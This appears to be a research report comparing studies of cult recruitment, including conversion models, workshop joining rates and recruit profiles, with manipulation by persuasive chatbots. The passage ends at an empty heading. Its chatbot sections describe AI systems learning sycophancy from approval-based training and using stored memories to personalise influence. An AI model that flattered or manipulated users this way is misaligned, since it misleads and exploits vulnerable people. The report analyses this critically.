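# What research on cult recruitment says about manipulation by persuasive AI

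## The question and the ideas it depends on

Cult recruitment is how groups that demand strong devotion to a leader or doctrine draw in new members. Psychiatrists, psychologists and sociologists have studied it for about sixty years, mostly by talking to people who joined, people who left and people who came to one meeting and never returned. People have recently begun to have a similar worry about chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, because they advise, praise and keep company with their users. This report asks whether knowing whom cults recruit, and how, tells us whom persuasive AI can manipulate, and how.

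Research on cult recruitment might help explain manipulation by persuasive AI in either of two ways. The same people could be open to both kinds of influence, or the same techniques could work whether a person or an AI uses them. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because a technique might work just as well when an AI uses it and still influence quite different people.

### Six terms

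*Cult* here means a group, religious or not, that demands strong devotion to a leader or doctrine and that critics accuse of exploiting its members. A meditation class starts to fit this definition when its teacher tells students to hand over their savings and stop calling their parents. In a 1989 preface to *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton listed three marks of such groups: a charismatic leader whom members increasingly worship, methods of "thought reform" like those he had studied in China, and exploitation of idealistic recruits.

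*New religious movement* is the neutral term sociologists use for many of the groups that others call cults. It fits groups that may be harmless, such as a congregation that formed around a living prophet forty years ago. Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024), in *‘Cult’ rhetoric in the twenty-first century*, report a survey with over 2,000 responses in which people commonly used "cult" and saw it as negative. Respondents saw "new religious movement" as neutral and used it less. Many clinicians still say "cult", perhaps because they see the people who were harmed, as a clinical review in Psychiatric Times suggests.

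*Recruitment* covers the steps from first contact to membership. For example, a student accepts a stranger's invitation to supper, then to a weekend in the country, and then moves into the group's house. Recruitment does not include what keeps the student there the following year.

*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. A friend who shows you the repair bills to talk you out of buying a car is persuading you. *Manipulation* works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness in judgement, as when the seller of the car invents a rival buyer. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts definitions of manipulation by incentive, intent, covertness and harm. No single one of these is enough to decide whether something is manipulation. For example, making organ donation the default raises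 registrations through inertia, but many people would call that benign. Intent is hard to apply to machines, and the paper ascribes it only where one can understand a system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective.

A *cognitive bias* is a regular tendency to judge in a way that departs from a stated standard of good reasoning. The usual example is sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive, even though the money is gone whether you stay or leave. Without a stated standard, calling people biased only means disagreeing with them. Believing that a Korean preacher is the Messiah, for instance, is not in itself a bias.

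### Credulous people, or ordinary people at a bad time

People who discuss cults often conflate two claims. The first is that recruits are credulous by nature and would have believed someone else if the cult had not reached them first. The second is that ordinary people become susceptible in certain circumstances, such as after a bereavement or a move to a new city, and that the same person would have ignored the recruiter a year earlier.

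The two claims predict different evidence. If people join cults because they are credulous, a test of credulity before first contact should identify the later recruits, and those same people should be easy for a chatbot to manipulate. If they join because of their circumstances, the test would reveal little about who joins, and the lesson for AI would depend on whether people turn to chatbots at the same low points in their lives.

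Few of the main writers hold either claim without qualification. Lifton thought that everyone has some potential for all-or-nothing commitment, but to varying degrees. The psychologist Edgar Schein, in *Brainwashing* (1960), concluded that genuine change in prisoners of the Chinese required both a predisposed prisoner and an unusually effective prison. Even the clinical psychologist Margaret Singer, whose account in *The process of brainwashing* is all about ordinary people, remarks that street-smart youngsters are hard to manipulate because they already look for a double agenda, so her account also allows for differences between people.

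### The brainwashing dispute

The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" to Western readers in the early 1950s, translating a Chinese colloquialism for the Communist programme of ideological remoulding. The research that followed began with American prisoners returning from the Korean War. The Military Psychologist (2023) reports nearly 4,000 psychological assessments and cites papers from that effort by Lifton, Schein and Singer, who became three of the best-known names in the later argument about cults.

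Lifton then spent seventeen months in Hong Kong, where he interviewed twenty-five Westerners and fifteen Chinese who had been through thought reform. Most of the Westerners came to him within days of leaving prison, and he spent an average of fifteen to twenty hours with each. He wanted to explain why missionaries had confessed to lurid espionage and arrived in Hong Kong unsure what they believed. He concluded that thought reform combined coercion with moral appeal, applied through confession and re-education. He rejected the popular idea that the method was irresistible.

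Schein described the process in stages. In "unfreezing", hunger, lost sleep, isolation and the contempt of cellmates wore down the prisoner's self-image. In "changing", he came to identify with one or more of those cellmates and found that seeing himself as they saw him offered a way out of his predicament. Whether the change lasted depended on how well it fitted his other values and on support at home. Schein estimated that perhaps fifty Western civilians went through this whole process, and few of them became lasting converts. For his 1961 book *Coercive Persuasion*, he interviewed fifteen released prisoners chosen because they had experienced the programme's full force. A sample chosen this way can help explain how the process works but can't show how often it does.

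Singer applied these ideas to cults. She argued that locked doors and violence are unnecessary and even counterproductive, and named six conditions that work instead: keeping the person unaware of the agenda, controlling their time and surroundings, creating powerlessness and dependency, suppressing old behaviour, instilling new behaviour, and presenting a closed system of logic. In one of her examples, a young man arrives at a lecture, sees a row of shoes by the wall and takes his own off, then hears soft voices and lowers his. He declined a second invitation, and two men hurried him out by the back door. Singer also matched her conditions to the eight criteria that Lifton had drawn from China, and gave examples of each from cults.

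| Lifton's criterion | What it means | An example from Singer |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members hear, read and tell each other | A "no gossip" rule stops members voicing doubts |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders arrange events so that they seem spontaneous | Leaders insist that nobody influenced members to come |
| Demand for purity | Everything is either pure or evil, and guilt never ends | Members judge themselves by an all-or-nothing standard |
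| Cult of confession | Members must expose their past and their private thoughts | The group later uses what they revealed against them |
| Sacred science | The doctrine is beyond question and also claims scientific precision | Leaders present themselves as heirs of Freud or Marx |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases cut thinking short | "Heavenly deception" stands for lying |
| Doctrine over person | Experience gives way to what the doctrine requires | A former school wrestler comes to call himself violent |
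| Dispensing of existence | Only insiders have a full right to exist | Members learn that outsiders are lower beings |

Steven Hassan, who belonged to Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church from 1974 to 1976, condensed this literature into the BITE model, which stands for control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. *Responding to Authoritarian Cults and Extreme Exploitations*, in *Psychiatric Times*, describes the model. Behaviour control includes requiring permission for major decisions and setting rules about sleep, diet and dress. Information control includes lying to newcomers and having members spy on each other. Thought control includes black-and-white doctrine and techniques for stopping doubts. Emotional control begins with love-bombing, or showering a newcomer with affection, and continues with guilt, fear and implanted phobias about leaving. A group counts as more controlling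 the more of these practices it uses. Support for the model has come chiefly from the many former members who recognised their own group in it, and according to the article, nobody had previously evaluated it quantitatively. A checklist that fits former members' experience may still fail to distinguish a cult from a strict monastery.

Singer and Hassan wanted to explain sudden, damaging changes in people, such as a medical student who drops out to follow a guru, or parents who beat a child because a leader told them to. Their information came largely from people who had been hurt and from their families. By the time of her book *Cults in Our Midst*, Singer had counselled or interviewed more than 3,000 current and former cult members, relatives and friends.

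In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), the sociologist Eileen Barker recalls asking how well-educated, middle-class young people came to join the Unification Church. At the time, deprogrammers were charging parents large sums to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they recanted. Barker interviewed members chosen at random from a list, usually for eight hours or more, gave questionnaires to members and control groups, and lived in the movement's centres. Most people who attended its workshops never joined, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its recruitment technique was irresistible. Barker also doubted members' claims that they had joined entirely by choice.

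James Richardson, in *A Critique of “Brainwashing” Claims About New Religious Movements*, criticised the extension of brainwashing theory from prisons to cults. Without physical coercion, he pointed out, the theory has to rely on "psychological coercion", which counts affection and guilt as force. He also noted that parents, therapists and rival churches benefit from the theory, and objected that it ignores the recruit's own will. Singer replied to the figures on joining that no programme works on everyone and that better-organised ones recruit more people. That is reasonable, but it would fit almost any joining rate.

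In May 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association rejected a report on deceptive persuasion from a task force led by Singer, saying it lacked scientific rigour. One outside reviewer objected that the field had no good, hard data, only flawed research and anecdotes from self-selected people. The board added that it didn't have enough information to take a position. People have since overstated what the board's memo contains. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* quotes a statement that treats the memo as a ruling that brainwashing theories are unscientific. The statement comes from the website of CESNUR, an Italian centre that opposes those theories.

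Some of the dispute is over what "brainwashing" means. Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing*, found the debaters imprecise about whether the word names a condition of someone's mind or a programme that a group runs. A group can run such a programme and fail with most of the people who encounter it. Each camp also relied on informants who suited its case. Thomas and Graham-Hyde, who work in the same field as the sociologists, concede that the field has favoured current members, whom movements can stage-manage for visitors. They also cite an estimate that only about 0.23 per cent of former members in Britain criticise their movement in public, so those who do may be unusual too.

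Little support remains for the claim that any method of persuasion is irresistible, and Lifton never made that claim. The more modest claim that a well-organised set of ordinary pressures can change some people a great deal is still defensible, and it is the one worth testing on AI. But much of the brainwashing literature describes life inside a group, so it is more useful for understanding why people stay than how they join.

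### How a chatbot learns to flatter

A chatbot starts out as a program that predicts the next fragment of text. Engineers run it over a huge amount of human writing and adjust its internal numbers until its predictions are good. That writing includes plenty of sales patter and emotional blackmail, and Carroll and colleagues list imitating it as one way a system can learn manipulative behaviour that no designer intended.

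The next stage trains the program on people's approval. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second program, which scores answers by predicting what people will prefer. In the usual method, the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the predicted odds that people choose one over the other. Engineers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

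Suppose a user submits a mediocre poem. One answer praises it and the other lists its faults, and raters choose the praise 55 times out of 100. The score gap is then about 0.2 in favour of praise. This gap is small, but training pushes the chatbot toward flattery whenever flattery is an option. A slight preference among raters can therefore become sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

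Carroll and colleagues argue that a system trained on approval, clicks or watch time may score well by manipulating people. They add that the incentive is stronger where the system can influence people easily, that training over long horizons gives it more opportunity to manipulate, and that a system with an incentive will not necessarily act on it. Other parts of training work against this incentive. For example, flattery doesn't improve a system's score on a mathematics problem with a checkable answer.

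A chatbot with stored memory can use information from earlier conversations. The software saves notes or passages from those chats and inserts them into the text the chatbot works from, without changing the underlying program. An answer can then draw on the user's divorce, or on a theory of prime numbers the user proposed in March. This is personalisation, which means fitting a message to what is known about its recipient. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study mostly by Google DeepMind staff, argues that personalisation and fluent language make assistants more helpful but also leave users open to inappropriate influence. Singer says cults extract personal information through confession, whereas chatbot users often volunteer it. A false but flattering claim from one chat can also be saved and used as a premise in the next.

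### What each kind of study can show

Field researchers who follow everyone at a recruitment workshop can count how many join and learn who brought them, but they cannot repeat the workshop without the singing, for example, to see whether it mattered. Researchers who compare members with non-members may find that the two groups reason differently, but if they test members only after they join, membership may have caused the difference. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to a technique, but they study low-stakes decisions, and agreeing to a small favour in a laboratory is very different from moving into a commune. Theorists can work out what would follow if a recruiter wanted to filter for gullible people, but they need other researchers' data to find out whether any recruiter does.

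Controlled trials of AI persuasion, like laboratory experiments, can establish that a conversation changed people's opinions. But a trial that lasts minutes is a poor guide to how a chatbot affects someone who has talked to it every night for a year. Tests on the AI systems themselves can reveal flattery or a tendency to single out susceptible users. Many of them use simulated users, though, and those tests can't show whether real people would give up their beliefs or savings.

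Chat logs and interviews capture the long, strange cases, but they come disproportionately from people who chose to share them or who ended up in trouble. The reviewer made the same complaint about Singer's task force in 1987. Usage figures cover far more people but reveal very little about what any of them believe. A single well-documented belief system that spreads among chatbot users proves that this can happen, but not how often it does. Trials of warnings and design changes test a remedy directly, and a remedy can work before anyone has established what caused the harm.

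## Field studies of recruitment: how many join, and through whom

Sociologists have studied recruitment by spending months with a group and noting who turns up, who stays and who leaves. The best-known account is *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965). It describes a small group on the West Coast of the United States whose members expected God to restore the world to the condition of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark disguised the group's name, but it was an early American branch of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church.

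A missionary whom Lofland and Stark call Miss Lee arrived from Korea in 1959. She won five committed followers in two years, and by the end of 1964 the group had more than 150. The early converts were mostly white Protestants under 35. They typically lived together, paid their wages from menial jobs into a common fund and spent their spare time looking for more converts. Lofland and Stark observed the group from early 1962 to mid-1963, and less closely for another year. They interviewed converts, families and workmates, along with people who had taken an interest but never joined.

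### Seven conditions

From this material they drew up seven conditions for becoming a full convert, which they pictured as a funnel. In theory the whole country could enter at the top, since the group wanted to convert America. Each condition reduced the number, and only a handful of people met all seven.

1. Tension: the person has felt for a long time that life falls short of what it should be. Elmer, a plywood worker who could barely read, wanted to be a scholar and inventor and had failed at college twice.
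2. A religious outlook on problems: the person looks for causes and cures in an unseen realm, and not in psychology or politics. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and a psychiatric ward, and never decided which explanation of his troubles to accept.
3. Seeking: the person finds conventional churches inadequate and goes looking for something better. One man attended Religious Science in the morning and a fundamentalist church in the evening.
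4. A turning point: old commitments have just ended or failed. One convert had failed the qualifying exams for his doctorate, and another had gone bankrupt after the city condemned his boarding house.
5. An affective bond with at least one member: Elmer recalled that when he met Miss Lee he didn't fully understand her message but wanted to unite with her.
6. Weak ties outside the group: nobody close to the person notices what is happening or objects to it. One newly married student came near to joining, but his wife was uncomfortable at the meetings. He chose her, while still thinking that the message was probably true.
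7. Intensive interaction: the person sees committed members every day. Miss Lee's first five followers agreed with her for months, but they gave her their time and money only after she moved in with two of them, a few dozen yards from the homes of two others.

Tension, a religious outlook and seeking describe a person before any contact with the group. The other four conditions concern timing and the people around them. Someone who met every condition except intensive interaction might sincerely profess the doctrine but would not work for the group.

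The model therefore covers both recruits who were already open to such a message and recruits whom the group met at a bad time. Lofland and Stark put more weight on timing and on friendships with members. They thought many other people had worse troubles than the converts did. They also doubted that the group's doctrine suited troubled people any better than the doctrines of other unusual religions did, and thought the group's advantage was that its members were present and made friends with them.

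Converts became attached to members while they still found the doctrine doubtful or even bizarre. Lester, a graduate student in linguistics, had turned his life over to Miss Lee, and weeks later he was still working through his intellectual objections. The two sociologists wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." A test of how readily people believe strange claims might well miss someone like Lester.

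All the evidence fitted the model, but this was a weak test because Lofland and Stark had built the model from the same people. They had full information on only 15 of the 21 converts they counted by mid-1963. All the converts belonged to one group, and Lofland and Stark warned that the model might not apply to other groups.

### Tests on other groups

In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the model on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement from Japan whose members chanted to a sacred scroll in the hope of material and spiritual benefits. Snow took part for a year and a half, going to meetings about three nights a week, without always telling people he was a sociologist. They also coded 504 members' testimonies from the movement's newspaper, 330 of which had usable details about the member's outlook, life events and route into the movement.

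In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies, including studies of the Unification Church, Nichiren Shoshu, Hare Krishna, the Mormons and a UFO cult.

| Condition | Snow and Phillips on Nichiren Shoshu | Greil and Rudy on ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | Members recalled three problems each, on average | Present in seven |
| Religious outlook | 22 per cent had one | Some earlier leaning in all but one |
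| Seeking | 22 per cent were seekers | Present in six |
| Turning point | 72 per cent mentioned an event that might count | Present in most |
| Bond with a member | 82 per cent came in through a friend or relative | Present in eight |
| Weak outside ties | Not needed | Present in six |
| Intensive interaction | Essential | Present in all ten, on a generous reading |

The high figures for tension and turning points are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because they depend on converts' memories. Snow and Phillips noticed that members learned from the movement to see their earlier lives as unhappy. One young man had thought he was "pretty cool" until months of chanting persuaded him that he had been "a total loser". Problems are also common among ordinary Americans. In a 1957 survey, about 41 per cent reported trouble in their marriages, and 19 per cent said they had at some time felt close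 to a nervous breakdown.

Members mentioned divorces and lost jobs, but they seldom called these turning points. They reserved the phrase for moments inside the movement. One woman, for example, felt born again after its leader waved to her at a convention in San Diego. Converts who tell a researcher that they joined at a turning point may therefore mean that joining itself was the turning point.

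The same objection applies to the young man's memory of having felt fine, which comes from a newspaper that the movement used to attract recruits. A better test is to measure people's distress during recruitment. Greil and Rudy knew of only one study that had done so, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), in which Galanter gave psychological tests to people attending Unification Church workshops. The attendees scored lower on well-being than a matched group of outsiders. Hindsight can't explain that result, so it is some evidence that unhappy people are more likely to attend, though many attendees never join.

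Recruits' ties outside the group mattered in some groups but not in others. Hare Krishna asked recruits to leave their jobs and families, and the public regarded its members as deviant. Greil and Rudy found that recruits to groups like this tended to be seekers with few close ties to hold them back. Nichiren Shoshu let members keep their ordinary lives and worked hard to look respectable. Its leaders urged members to keep up their friendships outside the group, because every friend was a possible convert.

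Greil and Rudy concluded that only affective bonds and intensive interaction seemed indispensable, which is a strong word for the evidence in their table. Bonds did not matter among the Mormons or in the UFO cult, though Greil and Rudy discounted the Mormon study because it contained no evidence that anyone's outlook had changed. They counted the UFO cult as having intensive interaction because it demanded total commitment, although its leaders did not encourage members to interact much. They had no evidence about intensive interaction among the Mormons.

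The UFO cult was treated as an exception, but it deserves more attention. Its recruits almost never became close to members before joining and got very little support from them afterwards. Snow and Phillips argued that these people hadn't really converted, since they were already spiritual seekers and saw the cult as the next step in their search. Even if that is right, the recruits still committed themselves to the group. A person who already holds most of a belief may need very little contact with others to act on it, which is relevant to people who develop strange ideas alone with a chatbot.

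In most of the other groups, the pressure came from people. In Nichiren Shoshu, the member who had brought in a newcomer did much of the work. This member answered questions, visited the newcomer's home to help with the chanting, introduced other members and took the newcomer out to recruit strangers. Leaders warned that newcomers who lost contact with this member would probably leave. Lofland and Stark had likewise described daily and even hourly access to believers. A chatbot can easily be available that often, but it cannot provide a group of people who live by the same doctrine.

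In all of these studies, it is also hard to tell joining from believing. Greil and Rudy complained that researchers often assumed that anyone who joined had changed their beliefs. They cite work suggesting that some people commit to Hare Krishna long before they understand its ideas, and that active members of the UFO cult kept doubting its leaders' teaching. So a group can recruit someone without first persuading them of its ideas, and a measure of changed opinions would not detect this.

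### Friends, relatives and strangers

Among the fifteen most active people in Snow's chanting group, ten had joined through friends or acquaintances, two through a spouse, one through another relative and two through strangers. The newspaper testimonies were similar, with 58 per cent naming a friend and 24 per cent a relative. But these figures cover only people who joined. Nobody counted the people who turned down a friend's invitation, so we can't work out how often such invitations succeed.

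In 1980, Stark and William Bainbridge published figures of that kind for Mormon missionaries. When missionaries knocked on doors without an introduction, about one attempt in 1,000 produced a convert. The rate was 7 or 8 per cent when a member had referred the person, 34 per cent when a member had set up an appointment, and 50 per cent when the meeting took place in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. Everton summarises the study in *Networks and Religion* as showing that people were much more likely to join if they first made friends with Mormons.

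The gap between one in 1,000 and one in two is too large to attribute to friendship alone. Members presumably invite the friends who seem most interested, and someone who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's home is already closer to joining than a stranger the missionaries approach. A fair test would randomly assign similar people to be approached by a friend or a stranger, but no church is likely to run one.

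According to the blog post *Networks and religion ties that bind* (2014), an article for Mormons also told them how to make these friendships: they should avoid or play down religion at first and mention only later that they were Mormons. This could count as manipulation, at least if the member made the friend in order to make a convert, though many people would consider it ordinary tact.

Some recruits seek out the group themselves. The LDS Church's *What Are Nonmembers Interested In?* (1977) describes a study of converts in which half had started looking into Mormonism because of a member's example and invitation, and 9 per cent because of missionaries. Another 36 per cent had made the first contact themselves because they wanted to find the truth. Chatbot users resemble this last group more closely than they resemble people invited by a friend, since users also start the conversation themselves.

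Everton nevertheless calls recruitment through social ties about as close to a law as the social sciences get. He cites a study of violent jihadists in which 83 per cent had joined through a social tie. One exception he gives is Hare Krishna, which made members cut their outside ties and so left them no friends through whom to recruit. Another is China's illegal house churches, which two researchers found drew many members from outside their own networks. Lewis (2014) goes further in *Sects & Stats*, using data on a variety of new religions to argue that friends and relatives are not always the main first contact, and that the main route changes as a movement develops. Researchers who visit a group only once would miss that change.

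Personal ties also help predict who leaves. Stark and Bainbridge studied a doomsday group in which only 14 per cent of the leaders' close relatives quit, compared with two-thirds of the members who had no family there. The relatives may have stayed because giving up the faith could also mean losing their family.

### How many people the workshops kept

By the 1970s the Unification Church was inviting possible recruits to residential workshops, which let researchers count everyone who came. Galanter followed people through a 21-day sequence in the United States that began with a two-day workshop. His sample, according to Barker, was 104 people. After the first two days 71 per cent dropped out, leaving about 30, and nine eventually joined. That was about 9 per cent of everyone who came and about 30 per cent of those who stayed past the first two days.

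People left for different reasons at different points. Those who stayed past the first weekend felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who went home. Among those who stayed, the eventual joiners felt no closer to the group and believed no more of its creed than the later dropouts, but they had weaker personal ties outside the group.

This fits the story of the student who chose his wife over Miss Lee. It also suggests that a person's opinion of a doctrine can predict whether they will hear more of it without predicting whether they will move in. Everton similarly writes that early Unification Church converts tended to have more ties to members than to everyone else. Still, Galanter compared about nine joiners with about 21 late dropouts, so the result could have changed if a few people had decided differently.

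Barker's count was about ten times larger, covering over a thousand people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Out of every 1,000, about 900 had no further involvement. About 80 joined for more than a week, and fewer than 40 were still members two years later. The Spectator's 1984 review of her book puts the share who joined for more than a week at 10 per cent. The difference may come from people who joined and left within days. On either figure, more than half of those who joined had left within two years.

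Galanter and Barker worked in different countries, yet both found that about one workshop guest in ten joined. Neither figure measures a recruiter's chance of winning over a stranger in the street, because everyone counted had already met the movement in some way and agreed to give up at least a weekend. Barker's surveys also covered 1,621 people who applied to attend, according to British Religion in Numbers, a catalogue of survey data, so selection began well before the workshop.

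Barker said on the radio that the Unification Church had fewer than 150 members in Britain. Indignant listeners rang in, including the head of an anti-cult group, who protested that he knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Barker replied that both statements could be true, because so many members left that the total stayed small.

The workshops in London may not have been typical. In the early 1970s the San Francisco Bay Area was the church's major source of recruits, and its recruiters there generally concealed what they were doing. Church members from around the country told Galanter that about half of all new members in those peak years had been recruited through deception. In a workshop he observed, leaders placed enough members in each small discussion group to control the conversation and head off dissent, often before a guest had voiced it.

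The movement had used concealment before. Lofland and Stark found that in Miss Lee's time, members recruited mainly by going to other groups' religious gatherings and posing as fellow seekers. Lester met a young housewife this way at a retreat. She felt a great love for him before they had spoken, and he took her to the beach and told her that the Messiah was on earth.

Flattery was common too. The Spectator describes hosts who never left guests alone and gave them constant attention meant to build confidence. A member in Liverpool told Barker she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco Barker received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". Joining rates can't show how much these tactics contributed, because neither Galanter nor Barker compared a workshop that used them with one that did not.

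### What a low joining rate can prove

Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, concluded from her counts that mind control could hardly explain membership adequately. Nine out of ten workshop guests did not join, and most of those who did left unaided within two years. Neither should have happened if the workshops could take over a guest's mind. Her figures are strong evidence against the belief that the techniques were almost impossible to resist or reverse, which had led parents to hire deprogrammers.

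Other defenders of the mind-control theory also argued, as Singer had, that no programme works on everyone. They compared mind control to a fishing net, where the small fish that slip through don't prove that there is no net. In their view, mind control is a set of conditions that a group imposes, and whether those conditions work depends on the person and the situation.

The defenders thought the rate was rather high. At the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings, they said, only about 1 per cent of the audience answered the call to come forward, and those people then went home to their jobs. The Unification Church kept almost 4 per cent of its guests after a short workshop, and many of them became full-time missionaries. The comparison is uneven because attending a stadium meeting for an evening takes much less commitment than agreeing to a residential workshop. But the defenders were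 right that the size of the change matters as well as the number of people who change. Persuading even a few guests in 100 to give up their careers is a considerable effect if almost none would otherwise have done so.

The net analogy is a good answer to the claim that low joining rates rule out any powerful influence, but it doesn't show that there was one. We can recognize a net without counting the fish it catches, whereas the evidence that a workshop controls minds is supposed to come largely from what happens to its guests. If mind control is defined as a set of conditions, low joining rates don't refute the theory, but somebody would still have to show that the conditions changed anyone.

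Some defenders added that recruitment only gives a group the opportunity to begin mind control, so the workshop does not test the full programme. This makes the leaving rates more important, because the people who joined lived in the movement, with its long hours and constant company, and most of them still left. The defenders answered that mind control can weaken, for example when doubts pile up or a member has a traumatic experience, and that it can be deadly when it lasts. Their main example was Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where Jim Jones and more than 900 followers died in 1978.

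Jonestown is a poor guide to how ordinary recruitment works, though it shows that a group can have a terrible hold on its members. Barker notes that nearly 300 of the dead were under 17 and that several people had been shot while trying to escape, so not everyone died willingly. The group also differed in important ways from most new religions. Even the organisations that campaigned against cults had not featured it in their literature before the deaths.

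The two camps disagree partly because they rely on different informants. Barker observes that supporters of the brainwashing theory relied heavily on former members who had been deprogrammed. Several researchers found that people who left on their own were considerably less critical of their movements. A therapist who meets only people a cult has hurt won't see the 900 guests out of 1,000 who went home on Sunday night, but a sociologist who counts all 1,000 may give too little thought to the 40 who stayed, or to how the group treated them.

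The workshop alone can't explain who joined in Barker's study, since the people who left had been through it too. Some of the explanation must lie in the guests themselves, their circumstances, or how they got on with particular members. Barker found differences in how joiners and other people thought and felt.

At Barker's rates, the Unification Church had to house and feed about 1,000 guests to gain fewer than 40 lasting members. A chatbot can talk to millions of people at little cost per conversation, so it could do a great deal of harm even with a success rate too low to sustain a church.

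## Comparisons of members with non-members: are recruits more credulous?

Barker wanted to know how people who joined the Unification Church differed from workshop guests who went home. She gave questionnaires to both groups and to a control group of people of similar age and background who had no connection to the movement. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists 224 British members and 217 workshop attenders, and dates the survey to 1978 and 1979.

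Most researchers in this field have had to study whoever volunteered. Barker could choose members at random, but getting access on her own terms took her about two years. The church also withheld part of each name on its membership list in case the list reached deprogrammers.

Barker reports in *In God's Name* that the people who joined did not have weak or highly suggestible characters, which is evidence against the idea that recruits are credulous by nature. They were disproportionately white, middle-class young people who hoped to make the world a better place, and they were often looking for a religious answer to its problems. A few had never been to a workshop and had joined after reading the church's scripture on their own.

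*Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book, reports that two-thirds of the Western members were men, mostly in their twenties, and that they were no less educated than other people. Many came from happy families, which Barker thought could be a reason for joining. Members also tended to have had a dip in happiness and self-confidence, but later in life than most people do.

Barker asked members and non-members what their ideals had been when the movement approached them. The answer that best distinguished members from non-members was "something", but they did not know what. Other possible answers included career success and spiritual fulfilment. This could mean that the movement attracted people with a vague longing. But members answered after joining, so hindsight may have shaped their answers, as it may have in Nichiren Shoshu.

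Nationality often mattered more than membership. British members had more in common with the British control group than with members in Europe or America, so there was no standard recruit even within one church. Among American members, 18 per cent said they hadn't realised which church they were joining until afterwards. A test of credulity would do little to explain those cases, because recruiters had hidden the church's identity from them.

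Barker's book *The making of a Moonie* has separate chapters on suggestibility and susceptibility. A suggestible person tends to accept whatever other people say. Someone who is stubborn about most things can still be susceptible to one particular message. For example, an idealist may be drawn to a group that promises to end war. Barker's joiners look more susceptible than suggestible.

Barker's result doesn't prove that suggestibility made no difference. With about 220 people in each group, a survey will usually detect a difference as large as 43 per cent against 30 per cent, but it can easily miss one of five percentage points. She also studied only one movement. But she later reviewed psychological tests in which other researchers had compared converts and former members with the general population, and these too gave little support to the idea that recruits were abnormally weak.

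Some clinical psychologists disputed those tests and argued that cults cause a recognisable mental disorder. Even if they do, that disorder can't explain why people joined. Psychiatric Times does list gullibility among the features that seem to make people receptive, along with stress, naive idealism and a lack of self-confidence. The list is based on clinical experience, and the same article places most members within the normal psychological range.

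The belief that recruits are gullible still persists. Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 232 Italian psychologists for *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* The psychologists mainly described members as vulnerable, suggestible and in need of belonging, and many had learned about the subject chiefly from non-academic sources. Tinelli and colleagues interpret the research as showing that people join because they receive a warm and flattering offer during a difficult period in their lives, and that not all recruits have a psychological disorder beforehand.

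### Age, education and stage of life

The new groups of the 1960s and 1970s attracted well-educated young people from prosperous and mostly secular homes, according to an article by the sociologist Lorne Dawson that Godfrey (2016) summarises in *Who Joins Cults — and How and Why?* One of the first members Barker got to know had a good history degree from Cambridge and a professor for a father. A century ago, groups such as the Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses drew most of their followers from the poor. Their preaching that the last would soon be first seemed to explain this, but it could not explain why prosperous young people joined the newer groups.

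Some researchers then proposed that recruits merely felt deprived of money, respect, love or moral purpose. Dawson objected that almost anyone could feel deprived of something, so the theory could not explain why some people who felt this way joined and many others did not. Barker made a similar complaint about a study that gave nine reasons why young adults join cults, including rebellion, adventure, idealism, dead-end jobs and a search for family. She wrote that readers of such explanations might wonder why not all young adults were members.

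In Dawson's own, narrower profile, recruits tend to have fewer and weaker social ties than other people, which fits Galanter's finding about those who stayed to the end of the workshops. They also tend to have little attachment to an established religion. But complete loners and people with no interest in spiritual questions seldom join.

Barker and the psychiatrist Saul Levine both concluded that joiners tended to come from stable, respectable homes where their parents encouraged them to be public-minded. Many were over-achievers. They got on well with their parents but had trouble building an independent adult life, and the world outside disappointed them. A movement then offered them a substitute family and a chance to act on the ideals they had grown up with. The People's Temple, the group that died at Jonestown, was one exception, because a large share of its members came from disadvantaged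 backgrounds.

This profile gives little support to the idea that recruits are credulous, but it may partly reflect where recruiters went. The psychologist Langone (2005) points out that the Unification Church focused on colleges at the time. A group that recruits on campuses will attract educated people aged about 20 even if 50-year-olds are just as susceptible.

*The Youth-Crisis Model of Conversion* (Lewis, 2014) argues that the profile is also out of date. Researchers had explained conversion as a crisis of adolescence or early adulthood, relying on surveys more than 25 years old. Lewis's figures on recruits to seven present-day movements did not fit that explanation. In six of the seven, the age at which people joined had gradually risen. He made an exception for true youth movements, such as Satanism on the internet.

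The rise in recruits' age may be smaller than it looks, because Lewis, in *Whatever Happened to Youthful Converts?*, worked backwards from data on current members. Someone who joined at 20 in 1970 could still have answered a survey in 2010, but someone who joined that year at 60 would have been 100. Early recruits will therefore seem younger than they were. But this problem hardly affects recent recruits, so there is still good reason to doubt that new members are mostly young.

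A similar difficulty affects *The Movement of Spiritual Inner Awareness* (Lewis, 2014), which compares 566 participants in the group of that name, surveyed by a colleague of Lewis's in 1998, with 531 whom Lewis surveyed in 2011. The group mixes Indian and New Age teachings. Participants' education, income and professional achievement had all risen between the surveys. The movement may have begun to attract more successful people, or the same people may have been 13 years further into their careers. Either way, the members did not obviously cope badly with ordinary life.

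### Unusual beliefs and distress

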